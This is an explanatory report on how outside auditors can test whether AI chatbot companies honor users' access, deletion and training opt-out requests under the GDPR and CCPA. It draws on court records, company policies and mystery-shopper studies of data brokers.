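# Outside audits of whether AI companies honor users' access, deletion and training opt-out requests

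## What users can ask of AI companies, and where their data sits

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude runs on its maker's servers, so the company receives whatever a person types into it. In the European Union, California and a number of other places, that person has some legal rights over the text. They can make an access request, which asks for a copy of their personal data and for information on how the company uses it, and they can ask the company to delete the data. Most of the big AI companies also offer a training opt-out, which is a setting, form or signal that tells the company not to use certain data to train its models.

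Companies handle these rights requests out of public view. A company may promptly confirm a deletion without deleting the data, so it helps to distinguish procedural compliance (handling the request as the rules require) from substantive compliance (actually changing what happens to the data).

Auditors differ in their access to a company's systems and records. In an insider audit, the company's own staff or a firm it has hired examines its databases, logs and code. In a regulator audit, a public authority does so, using legal powers to demand records. California has both kinds, since the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require some businesses to carry out a cybersecurity audit every year and also provide for audits by the agency. In an outsider audit, people without privileged access, such as academics, journalists, consumer groups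 and organized users, send requests, use the product and study what comes back. They cannot inspect a company's databases, but they do not need its cooperation and can send the same request to many companies at once.

### The legal rights and their deadlines

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. NAIH, Hungary's data protection authority, lists the rights it gives people: access to their data with a free copy, correction, deletion, restriction of processing, portability, and objection to processing. Access, deletion and objection matter most for chatbots. When a company provides the copy, it must also explain what it uses the data for, who receives it and how long it plans to keep it. A company can refuse deletion in some cases, for instance where another law requires it to keep a record or it needs the data for a court case. People can object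 when a company justifies processing by its own "legitimate interests", one of the six grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of personal data. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh the person's own.

The same deadline applies to all of these requests. Under *Rights of the data subject*, a chapter of the GDPR, a company must report what it has done without undue delay and within one month of receiving the request. It may take two further months if requests are complex or numerous. Ireland's Data Protection Commission adds in *How long will it take?* that the company must announce and explain any extension within the first month. The commission also says that a company that takes no action must still write within the month, give its reasons and tell the person they can complain. Companies may also refuse requests that are plainly unfounded or excessive,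 which can include access requests filed only to test a company.

California's counterpart is the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford study of AI developers' privacy policies by King, Klyman and colleagues, lists six rights under the act: to know what a business has collected, to delete it, to correct it, to opt out of its sale or sharing, to limit the use of sensitive information, and to receive equal treatment when using the other five. The right to know is California's version of the right of access. According to a California State Assembly committee summary, it covers the purposes of collection, the categories of people who receive the data, and the specific pieces of information the business holds.

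In California, a business must confirm that it has received a request to know or to delete within 10 business days, and answer it within 45 calendar days. It can extend this to 90 days if it tells the person why. The 45 days run from receipt and include any time spent checking the person's identity, and a business that cannot verify the requester in that time may refuse. Requests to opt out of sale or sharing need no such verification, and the business must comply as soon as it feasibly can, no later than 15 business days after receiving the request.

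California's deletion right has limits. A business can comply by erasing, de-identifying or aggregating the data. It can leave data on backup systems until it restores the backup or next uses it for a sale, a disclosure or a commercial purpose. The right also does not cover information that a business obtained from third parties. In August 2026, legislators passed SB 923, a bill to close that last gap, and sent it to the governor, according to *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the CPPA's newer name for itself. The gap is wide for AI companies. A Californian can ask a company to delete her chats but has a much weaker claim over what it scraped about her from the web, because the CCPA also excludes most publicly available information.

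### Which of these rights reach AI training

Neither law explicitly gives people a right to keep their data out of AI training. In the EU, people can use the right to object for this purpose if the company relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training. If it relies on consent, they can withdraw their consent. A European who turns on a training opt-out may therefore be exercising a legal right, to which the company must respond within one month.

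In California, the same switch is mostly a voluntary promise by the company. The CCPA's opt-out stops a business from selling personal information or sharing it with third parties for advertising, and a company that trains its own model on its own users' chats does neither. Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that sends this opt-out to every website automatically, therefore doesn't stop such training either. Users can also limit the use of their sensitive information, which could cover what they tell chatbots about their health, but the CPPA regulations exempt any use that is reasonably necessary and proportionate for improving the business's own service. The regulations give the example of a car rental company that tests its text-recognition software on customers' driver's licenses. An AI company could argue that training a chatbot on chats is the same thing on a larger scale, though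 it seems unsettled whether that would count as proportionate.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can make businesses keep to the data practices they announce, as King and colleagues explain. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) notes that few rules directly govern a chatbot that uses people's confidences to persuade them or sell to them, so companies' own promises carry a lot of weight. But these promises come without a statutory deadline, and companies can rewrite them. Until September 2025, for example, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users sent feedback or otherwise agreed. Since then, it has trained on them unless users switch the setting off.

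### Where one message goes

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has just learned she has epilepsy, and asks whether she can still drive. She sees one conversation, but the company is likely to hold several copies or traces of it, made for different purposes and kept for different lengths of time. Whether a later request about her data covers a given copy depends mostly on whether the company can still find that copy through her account and whether it has a legally accepted reason to keep it.

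Companies disclose a good deal about what users can ask of them and where user data sits, but the information is scattered. King and colleagues had to read six documents for OpenAI alone. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies, help pages and screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood in February 2026. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documentation of 30 AI products in October 2026.

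The copy of a chat that users know about is the one in their chat history, which they can read and delete. A deleted chat disappears from the screen before the company erases it, which may take up to 30 days under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. Private modes keep a chat out of the history, but the company still stores it on its servers. Kochar and colleagues found that Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days, Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, and the search company Perplexity keeps its incognito threads for 24 hours.

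If the product has a memory feature, the company may also have stored a short note, such as "has epilepsy", for use in later conversations. Christakis points out in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that memory creates a separate data store. Deleting the conversation does not necessarily delete the note. Kochar and colleagues built a small assistant that lets users control archiving, recall and profiling separately. In one session the user mentions being vegetarian and on a tight budget, and in the next asks about restaurants. The user could let the assistant archive the first session but not recall it in the second, or let it keep transcripts but not build a profile from them.

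Companies also keep backend records, meaning server logs, backups and whatever their safety systems have set aside. Automated classifiers scan chats for misuse, and flagging a chat changes how long the company keeps it. Anthropic retains flagged chats for up to two years and the classifiers' numerical scores for up to seven, so Christakis calculates that a chat flagged in 2026 could leave a score on file until 2033. Google keeps Gemini chats for up to 72 hours even for people who have turned off activity saving. On its developer interface, which other companies use to build products on Gemini, it keeps all inputs and outputs for 55 days.

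The law allows much of this, within limits. In California, a business that refuses part of a deletion request has to explain the exception it relies on, delete everything the exception does not cover, and use the data it keeps only for the purpose the exception allows. Courts can also prevent deletion. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe a federal court order of May 2025 in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI that required the company to preserve consumer chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's 30-day deletion schedule did not apply for some months.

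All five companies that Christakis examined reserve the right to have employees or contractors read users' chats to check quality or safety. Google and Anthropic first disconnect the chat from the user's account, which helps hide her identity from the reviewer but also keeps her from retrieving or deleting the reviewed copy. Google keeps reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if she deletes her activity. Under the GDPR, a company can decline a request if it shows that it can't identify the person. A company could give this reason for a copy with no account attached, but it may be wrong, because the text itself can identify her. King and colleagues cite reporters who spoke to contract workers reviewing chats for Meta and identified at least one person from the material.

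If training is on, her message may also go into a training corpus, the collection of text that engineers prepare for a model. Companies train in periodic runs, so a deletion or opt-out that arrives before a run can keep the text out, and one that arrives afterwards may not. Anthropic is unusually explicit that turning off its training setting stops the use of new chats but may not affect runs already underway or models already trained. The same setting controls how long Anthropic keeps chats, which is up to five years for people who allow training and 30 days for people who do not, although deleting a chat overrides the longer period. In California, a company that properly de-identifies the text by removing her identity has met the deletion right, even if the rest of the text stays in the corpus.

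Training turns the corpus into weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model produces. An engineer cannot look up a user's message in the weights and delete it, yet a model can sometimes memorize a passage closely enough to reproduce it. Christakis notes that an opt-out applies to future training and cannot reliably remove the influence of text the model has already been trained on. The strongest American remedy so far has come from a regulator, the FTC, rather than from a user's deletion request. King and colleagues count three cases in which the FTC made companies delete both the personal data they had used for training and the resulting algorithms. None of the three companies was a large chatbot developer.

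### What companies offer

Training on consumer chats is the default across the industry. King and colleagues coded 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of them as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats unless the user opts out. They found no clear way to opt out at Meta. Their evidence is thinnest for Amazon, whose privacy policies did not mention AI training, so they relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Nine months later, Christakis reached much the same result for a set that included Grok and DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's public documents are vague about the default and how to opt out. The study leaves out business plans, where companies typically exclude customers' data from training unless the customer opts in.

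| Service | Training on consumer chats, February 2026 | What opting out costs | What a feedback click does after an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default; users can switch it off in settings or through a privacy portal | Nothing; history stays | Lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation |
| Gemini | Generally on while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Saved chat history | Gives Google the last 24 hours of chats (Kochar and colleagues, October 2026) |
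| Claude | On by default since September 2025; users can switch it off in settings | No features; storage falls from five years to 30 days | Opts the conversation into data collection (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) |
| Grok | On by default; separate settings on X and on grok.com | Nothing; access stays | Lets xAI train on the conversation |
| DeepSeek | Policy allows it; default unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

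The exception in the last column is easy to miss. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers, and a user who has opted out of training but clicks one lets the company train on the conversation anyway. On ChatGPT and Grok, that means the entire conversation, not just the rated answer. Choosing between two answers shown side by side in ChatGPT has a similar effect, according to Mireshghallah and Li. xAI explains the exception on a help page but not on the screen where users opt out, Christakis found. Feedback also affects how long data is kept, and Anthropic keeps feedback data for up to five years. An opted-out account therefore does not by itself establish that a company promised not to train on a particular chat, and anyone testing such a promise needs to know whether the user ever gave feedback.

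Kochar and colleagues conducted the widest recent survey of these controls. They started with 22 companies, picked from rankings of the largest technology firms, the most valuable AI firms and the most used chatbots. Four had no suitable product, which left 30 products from 18 companies. An AI model retrieved policies, help pages and developer documentation, and the researchers then checked every page by hand. Among products where the control applied, 18 of 29 documented a training opt-out and 18 of 28 documented a way to turn off or limit memory. Almost all products (27 of 30) had deletion controls, but only 6 let users opt out of human review. For access, 20 of 30 documented a route for privacy-law requests, but only 5 documented a way for users to export their data.

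The figure of 18 in 29 is imprecise because the sample is small (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 77%). Companies do not necessarily train on everyone's data in the eleven products without a documented opt-out, since the 30 products include developer platforms and workplace tools as well as consumer chatbots. The researchers did all their checks from inside the United States, so they may have missed controls that companies offer only to Europeans. They also could not always see settings behind a login or in business contracts.

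Companies often document their controls poorly. Only 40% of the settings and actions came with a statement of their default state, and the share was 19% for opt-outs that users make by writing to the company. More importantly, Kochar and colleagues recorded which controls companies describe, not whether the controls work. They use the example of an agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, to show why this is hard to check. If the agent runs on the user's own machine, the user can inspect the device and confirm that no session data remains. If it runs on the company's servers and completes a purchase overnight, the user has to trust that the company deleted the data.

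## What it means to honor a request

Suppose the woman who told a chatbot about her epilepsy asks the company to delete the conversation, and two days later gets an email confirming the deletion. The company has honored her request only if six things are true: she had a way to ask, the company accepted the request, it answered on time, its answer was complete and true, it changed what it does with the data, and the change lasts. Someone outside the company can easily check some of these conditions but can hardly check others.

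| Claim | What an outsider can observe | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A route exists | The form, setting or address, and whether it works | Some customers have no route, or the form leads nowhere |
| The company accepts the request | An acknowledgement, a demand for more identification, or a refusal | The company turns away a genuine requester, or accepts the request and loses it |
| It answers on time | The dates of the request and the reply | The reply is punctual but settles nothing |
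| The answer is complete and true | Its contents, compared with what the requester already knows | The company leaves out data the requester has never heard of |
| It handles the data differently | Side effects, such as the text turning up in the product or in a model's output | The company keeps a copy that never surfaces |
| The change lasts | The same side effects, checked again over months or years | A backup restores the data, or a new policy resets the choice |

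Procedural compliance covers how users can submit a request, whether the company accepts it and how long the company takes to respond. Substantive compliance covers what happens to the data, and for how long. The accuracy of the company's response connects the two, because a company that confirms a deletion is making a claim about its own databases.

What matters most depends on the type of request. An access request asks for a copy of the person's data, so a full and accurate copy is most of what matters. A training opt-out often gets no reply, only a menu setting, so honoring it depends almost entirely on the two claims that outsiders can see least. A company can also act on a request properly but reply badly, or the reverse. If it erases a European user's chat within an hour but never writes back, it has done what the user wanted but missed the GDPR's one-month deadline for responding.

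Auditors also need to decide what a company must do to honor a request. Users' expectations are not a reliable standard. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health and found that they were often unsure or mistaken about how companies delete data. The law and the company's published promises are more reliable, but both contain exceptions, so a company can keep a chat that a user asked it to delete and still have complied.

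### From a confirmation to a deletion

A user who believes a company's message that it has deleted her data is assuming that the company found the right data, that the sender knew what had happened to it, that "deleted" covered every copy, and that nothing stopped or reversed the deletion afterwards.

A company that confirms a request may not have looked for any data. If it sends the same confirmation in response to every form, including forms submitted for invented people, nobody can learn anything about their data from it.

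A company may honestly confirm a deletion before it has erased the data. OpenAI, for example, allows itself 30 days to erase a chat. Mireshghallah and Li found in 2025 that Google's deletions could take up to two months and that its encrypted backups could last up to six. An auditor who managed to find the data in the first week would therefore not have found a breach.

A company that reports data as "deleted" may also have deleted only the main copy. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, described a set of 78 million ChatGPT conversations from which the company had removed identifying details. If a user deletes the original chat, the copy in that set could remain, and OpenAI might be unable to find it through her account.

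The deletion can be reversed too, for instance when engineers restore an old backup, and a court can forbid it before it happens.

Some of the best public evidence that OpenAI deletes chats comes from its opponents in court. The News Plaintiffs complain that it destroyed billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had held with history switched off. They want sanctions, so they have a reason to make the destruction sound large. But OpenAI itself told the court that it had not retained a "fraction" of consumer conversations, citing users' requests and privacy laws. This evidence is stronger than anything an outsider could learn by sending requests, though it covers the chat logs and not every other copy.

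### From a silent model to removed data

Another common inference starts from the model. An auditor asks it about the woman, gets nothing, and concludes that the company has removed her data. This also needs several premises:

- The company trained the model on her data in the first place. If it never did, the model would have revealed nothing whether or not the company acted on her request.
- A model that retained the data would have revealed it under this test. A model can learn from a passage without being able to recite it, and one that can recite it may need the right opening words.
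- Nothing between the model and the auditor suppressed the answer. Companies can put filters around a model that block certain outputs and leave its weights alone.
- Data missing from the model is missing everywhere else. This is plainly false as a general rule, since her message could sit in the chat logs, or in the corpus for the next model, while the current model knows nothing about it.

### Why one failure counts for more than one clean result

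If a company promises always to honor deletion requests, one well-documented failure shows that it broke the promise. The documentation has to rule out innocent explanations, though. The text might have reached the model from another website, the user might have clicked a feedback button that overrode her opt-out, the deadline might not have passed, or the company might have had a lawful reason to keep the data. One failure is also little evidence of how often failures happen, and the company may still honor nearly all requests.

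How strongly a clean result supports compliance depends on how likely the test was to detect a breach. Suppose a company ignores a share *r* of requests, and the auditor's test detects each breach with probability *d*. Then *n* requests will all come back clean with probability (1 − *rd*)ⁿ. An auditor who sends 60 requests and finds no breaches can rule out, with 95% confidence, breach rates above roughly 3/(60*d*). That limit is about 5% if the test detects every breach. If it detects only one in ten, the limit rises to about 50%, and a company that ignored a third of all requests would still pass about 13% of the time.

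This assumes that requests fail independently of one another, which is doubtful. A single software fault could affect every account with memory switched on and no others, and an auditor whose test accounts all had memory switched off would miss it however many requests they sent. The auditor also has to know *d*, which requires a positive control, a case where the effect is known to be present. If *d* is zero, even a large number of clean results is no evidence that the company honors requests.

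### Chats that a court ordered OpenAI to keep

In 2025, outside deletion tests of ChatGPT would have had a *d* close to zero. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and it and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their work. In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could set deleted chats apart or anonymize them. OpenAI did not say that it would. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI* (2025), Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

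OpenAI (2025) wrote to Wang the next day that the order made it disregard its commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Wang declined to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge on June 26 and accepted the inference that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

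OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists who was affected by the order. It covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers. It exempted the Enterprise and Edu plans, as well as developers with a zero-data-retention agreement, whose text OpenAI does not store.

The two sides then negotiated the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved on October 9. It ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

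OpenAI says the remaining store holds data from April to September 2025. The April start fits its 30-day schedule, since a chat deleted in mid-April would still have been awaiting erasure when the order came. The stipulation gives no end date for this store, and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the case was still before Stein in November 2026.

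When someone in Chicago deleted a ChatGPT chat in July 2025, the request went through, and under OpenAI's policy the chat left the account immediately. OpenAI says it moved such chats to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, but it did not erase them. This was consistent with its promise to erase chats within 30 days unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons. An auditor should probably record this as a lawful exception to deletion, rather than a completed deletion or a breach, and then ask whether OpenAI told people. The company published its explanation on June 5, more than three weeks after the court order to keep deleted chats.

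It is less clear that an American court order was a good enough reason to keep Europeans' data. OpenAI raised the GDPR question on its own page but answered only that it had to follow the law and disagreed with the demand. The later exemption released OpenAI from the duty to keep European chats, but European users cannot see whether it then erased them.

In their sanctions motion, the publishers say that OpenAI went on deleting logs while the order to keep them was in force, and had to replace over a million of the 20 million chats sampled for the case because the originals were gone. OpenAI answered that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). If the publishers are right, some users got the deletion they had asked for even though OpenAI was telling them it had to keep their chats.

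Other companies could face similar orders. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, law firm partners Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) advise clients to prepare with systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product line. Mireshghallah and Li add that national security letters and police requests can make companies retain data without users learning of it.

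### Names that ChatGPT would not produce

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found five more names that caused the same error: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, dates the incident to November 30. A reporter at 404 Media, a technology news site, found that typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, also triggered the error.

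The names failed only in the ChatGPT apps. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out at the time that OpenAI's developer interface was unaffected (Willison, 2024). This strongly suggests that the block was a filter around the model, and that the weights could still produce the names. Willison also noted that many of the six people had complained of being defamed by ChatGPT.

Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT produced false statements that he had been imprisoned for bribery, when he was in fact a whistleblower. OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the statements, according to the technology site TechSpot. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* argues that OpenAI hard-coded the blocks on names to avoid legal threats. OpenAI would not explain the blocks, Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

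No public evidence shows that the six people had asked for deletion, so the case doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored such a request. But it shows how a company could appear to comply with one. A filter may mostly satisfy someone who asked a company to stop spreading a falsehood, but it doesn't fulfill a deletion request, because it only hides the data from people using the app. An auditor who tested only the app would find no sign that the data was still there.

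A filter is also easy to undo. TechSpot found that ChatGPT soon began producing "David Mayer" again, while the other five names stayed blocked. A filter can also be too broad, since anyone who shared one of the six blocked names could not use ChatGPT to discuss themselves. Comparing the app with the developer interface revealed this filter, but it would not reveal one that a company applied to both.

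### Deletions and opt-outs that come after training

Now suppose the company erases the woman's chat from every log and backup, but has already trained a model on it. OpenAI promises "permanent deletion from OpenAI systems", and a model is arguably one of its systems. According to Mireshghallah and Li, xAI explicitly warns that data it has already processed cannot be removed from its models. They also report that the EU forced X to delete data it had processed illegally between May and August 2024, though only for European users. Deleting that data from storage would not by itself have changed a Grok model already trained on it.

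It seems best to give separate verdicts on storage and on the model. The verdict on the model should depend largely on whether it has memorized the deleted text. If it can still reproduce a user's account of her diagnosis, the company still holds a copy in every sense that matters to her. The strictest standard is machine unlearning, which requires the model to behave as if it had never seen the data. By that standard, almost no company honors any deletion request that arrives after training, even when no one could recover the message from the model.

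A training opt-out that covers only future data is easier to judge, because the company has announced the limit. If a user opts out on March 1 and a model later reproduces something she typed in February, the company has still kept its promise. Reproducing something she typed in April would break it, unless an exception such as feedback applies. Under Anthropic's terms in 2025, a user could not take back feedback she had already submitted. A European's objection under the GDPR arguably goes further than these opt-out settings, because the company has to stop using the data, which could include older chats collected for training but not yet used.

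An opt-out may also fail to cover people who never thought they needed one. When Anthropic changed its training default, it gave existing users until September 28, 2025, to opt out. Someone who had chosen Claude for its old policy had to act to keep the same protection. If they didn't, Anthropic would not have ignored a request, because they had never needed to make one under the old policy.

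## Mystery-shopper audits: requests from real people

In a mystery-shopper audit, real people make rights requests about their own data without telling the company it is being tested, and the auditor records how the company responds. The name comes from retail, where shops hire people to pose as customers and report on the service. The method mostly measures whether the company follows the required procedures. It can also partly test whether an answer is complete, because users know some of what the company should hold about them.

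The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), a British guide for regulators, uses the term more broadly, as another name for a crowd-sourced audit. In such an audit, users record what a platform shows them, either by reporting it themselves or through a browser extension. An audit of rights requests also relies on real users, but they record how the company handles their requests.

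### Planning the requests

The auditor first has to choose companies, ideally from a list compiled by someone else, so they cannot pick only the ones they already suspect. California has such a list for data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with. Brokers must register with the state every year, so a researcher can try to contact all of them. Without a register, popularity is a reasonable guide. In *Needle in the Haystack*, Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel (2023) chose 27 online services mainly by number of visitors.

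The wording of the auditor's request can change the result a lot. Herrmann and Lindemann (2016), in *Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure*, asked the makers of 150 popular apps in Germany for their data, under the law that preceded the GDPR. They used invented users, but the lesson holds for real ones. An informal email got a satisfactory answer from 22% of the companies. A week later they wrote to the rest again, citing the law and announcing a complaint to the regulator, and the share rose to 43%. Few ordinary users would send the second letter, so 22% is closer to most people's experience. An auditor should decide beforehand whether to send reminders, and report the results before and after them.

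Participants write as ordinary customers and don't mention the research, to hide the purpose of their requests. They should still want the data, since companies in the EU may be able to refuse requests filed only as a test. A new email address for each participant, used for nothing else, also helps. If marketing emails arrive there, the company has probably misused the request.

Participants also need to agree in advance on what proof of identity they will provide. If a company demands a passport scan and the participant refuses, the auditor should record the failed request separately from requests the company ignored.

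Herrmann and Lindemann sorted the results of their requests into satisfactory, incomplete, denied and missing replies, with a separate category for companies they could not reach. They called a reply satisfactory only if it contained the data they had seen the app send to the company. Chatbot users can do a similar check by saving their own conversations and comparing them with the company's reply. An automatic acknowledgement should not count as an answer.

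The auditor should write down which companies or requests to exclude, and why, before any replies arrive. Otherwise, the auditor could remove awkward cases after seeing how they affect the result.

### One researcher and 454 data brokers

van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, set out to send an access request to all 543 data brokers on California's 2024 register. One member of the team at the University of California, Irvine, a California resident, filed every request under their own name between late 2024 and early 2025. The team chose access requests because a broker can confirm a deletion without checking whether it has any data. To answer an access request properly, it has to search its database.

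Of the 454 brokers analyzed, 259 (57%) answered and 195 (43%) never did, although 69 of those 195 had acknowledged the request. Only 51.5% of the brokers answered on time, and 5.3% answered after the 45-day deadline without asking for an extension. Half of the brokers that answered did so within six days. Brokers that took requests through an online form answered 71.5% of the time, compared with 42.4% for those that took them by email.

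Only 22 brokers supplied any information. Most of the others that answered said they had no data on the researcher, which the team could not check. One broker that never answered the request clearly held the researcher's current address, because its multiple-choice identity quiz listed that exact address as an option.

The researcher had to disclose a lot of personal data to make these requests. Almost all brokers asked for a name and an email address, 192 for all or part of a home address, and 103 for a phone number. Forty-five asked for data that California law treats as sensitive, such as a signature, a selfie, a government ID or a Social Security number. Only two of the six brokers that asked for a full Social Security number completed the request. About 95% of the brokers either never answered or had held no data about the researcher beforehand, so the audit gave many companies new personal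 data.

Other people's data can also leak. One broker sent a car insurance file that contained seven of the eight characters of a housemate's driver's license number. Volunteers should know about both risks before they agree to take part.

### What the 43% leaves out

The team left out 89 of the register's 543 entries. Fifty were duplicates, and it excluded ten more for reasons such as an insecure website or a demand for information the researcher did not have.

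The team classed the remaining 29 as noncompliant. Their websites were down, they published no way to file a request, or their email addresses bounced. Two could be reached only by phone and offered no way to leave a message, and one demanded a notarized document, which California forbids unless the company pays for the notary. Adding these 29 to the 195 silent brokers gives 224 failures among 483 brokers, or 46%. Counting late answers as failures too raises the rate to just over half. Dividing the 195 by all 543 entries gives 36%, but this treats duplicates and unreachable brokers as if they had answered.

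An auditor can avoid much of the confusion by publishing the count at every step, from the original list to the final answers. Even then, the 43% measures only how often brokers ignored one person who asked once. It excludes brokers that never registered, and the team thinks their compliance is probably worse.

### Three volunteers for each company

The American consumer organization Consumer Reports had used volunteers for a similar test in May and June 2020. It recruited 543 Californians to try using the state's new right to opt out of the sale of their data. Software randomly assigned them to brokers on the broker register, which then had 234 entries, and they tested 1.8 brokers each on average. They filled in a survey right after each attempt and were prompted to fill in others after one week and after 21 days, roughly when the legal deadline of 15 business days runs out. The final analysis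 covers 642 requests by 403 people, with three requests for each of 214 brokers.

In these repeated tests, the result could depend on who was asking. The law required each broker to put a "Do Not Sell" link on its homepage. All three testers failed to find the link on 12.6% of the sites, and at least one failed on 42.5%. The testers disagreed on about 30% of the sites, where a single tester could have reached either result. Staff then checked the sites where all three had failed and found that at least 24 companies had no link on their homepage. Five others had a link that every tester had missed.

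Volunteers gave up on 7% of requests and got stuck on another 7%. Many were unwilling to prove who they were. Six of the seven who reported that a broker had asked for a selfie refused, as did 10 of the 17 asked for a picture of a government ID.

Only 18% of requests ended with a clear confirmation that the broker had stopped or would soon stop selling the data. In another 46%, the volunteer was still waiting or unsure, but those requests did not necessarily fail. In 116 of the 247 cases where a volunteer was waiting for the broker, their last report came within two days of the request, long before the deadline. In 81 cases, the volunteer was still waiting after 21 days, but even those brokers may have complied, because California did not then require companies to tell people that they had processed an opt-out.

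### Why earlier response rates are hard to compare

Researchers have run many such tests since 2016. The table combines the comparison in *Consumer Beware!* with a newer one in *Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues, 2026), a study that used invented identities. The requests were for access in all but one case, and most relied on European law.

| Who received the requests | When | Requests | Who asked | Answered |
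|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone apps | 2015–2019 | 216–224 | Real people | 77–83% |
| Smartphone apps | 2016 | 144 | Invented users | 55% |
| Popular websites | 2016 | 119 | Invented users | 77% |
| Online tracking services | 2018 | 36 | Real people | 58% |
| Popular websites (data portability) | 2018 | 229 | Real people | 75% |
| Popular websites | 2019 | 55 | Real people | 93% |
| Popular websites | 2020 | 317 | Real people and pseudonyms | 71% |
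| Popular websites | 2021 | 40 | Real people | 93% |
| Popular websites | 2021 | 109 | Real people, identified only by IP address | 57% |
| Smartphone apps (California) | 2023 | 109 | Invented users | 81% |
| Data brokers (California) | 2024–2025 | 454 | Real people | 57% |

The rates run from 55% to 93%, but they can't be used to rank industries by compliance because they count different outcomes. For example, the data brokers and the websites tested in 2021 both had a rate of 57%. Most of the data brokers counted had searched their records and reported the result, while the websites had written back to refuse, because none would accept an IP address as proof of identity.

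Researchers also count answers differently. For the California test listed above, Samarin, Kothari and colleagues (2023) sent requests to 109 app developers. Their paper, *Lessons in VCR Repair*, reports that 80 responded (73%) and 69 gave a substantive reply (63%), while van Kempen and colleagues list the same study at 81%. The gap is larger for the study of tracking services, which Samarin and colleagues list at 89% and van Kempen and colleagues at 58%. Samarin and colleagues describe the 58% as the share of companies that delayed their response. They list the long-running app study at 19–26%, compared with van Kempen and colleagues' 77–83%. The two teams probably counted different outcomes, and one of them may have misread a source.

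Results also depend on how many letters the auditors send. Herrmann and Lindemann's 55% for apps in 2016 includes replies to their second, formal letter. It combines 43% satisfactory answers with 12% incomplete ones.

Requests are also easier to handle when the company knows the requester. Most of the websites could look up an account, whereas most data brokers had never heard of the researcher. An AI company is more like the websites when a user asks about their chats, and much like a data broker when someone without an account asks what it has scraped about them.

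### Filing requests for other people

Volunteers often drop out because requests can take months and several rounds of letters. In OpenSCHUFA, a German campaign that crowdsourced access requests to the country's main credit-scoring agency, people completed and shared only about 4,000 of 30,000 requests. Under delegated access, participants instead authorize a researcher to file and pursue the requests for them.

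*Amplifying Privacy* (Asghari, van Biemen and Warnier, 2021) tested access requests made on behalf of ten people in the Netherlands in 2018. One researcher met each participant for about an hour to list organizations that probably held their data. Participants approved each organization separately, signed a form delegating their right of access, and provided a secure copy of their identity card. The researcher then sent standardized letters to 116 organizations. Each participant had a mailbox on the project's email system, so they could read every message, take over the correspondence or withdraw.

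The researcher spent an average of 1.5 hours on each request, compared with one hour in two earlier studies that guided participants through the process. The participants' time fell from 1–1.5 hours to 20 minutes. Although 81% of the organizations answered, only 51% complied once the team took the deadline and the quality of the answers into account.

Because participants already dealt with the organizations, the method could test ones such as dentists and city councils, where a researcher cannot just open an account. The researcher could also argue with organizations that resisted. Many did not readily accept a request made on another person's behalf, even though the GDPR does not forbid it, and the researcher often had to quote the Dutch civil code to them. Some also contacted participants directly and pleaded with them to withdraw.

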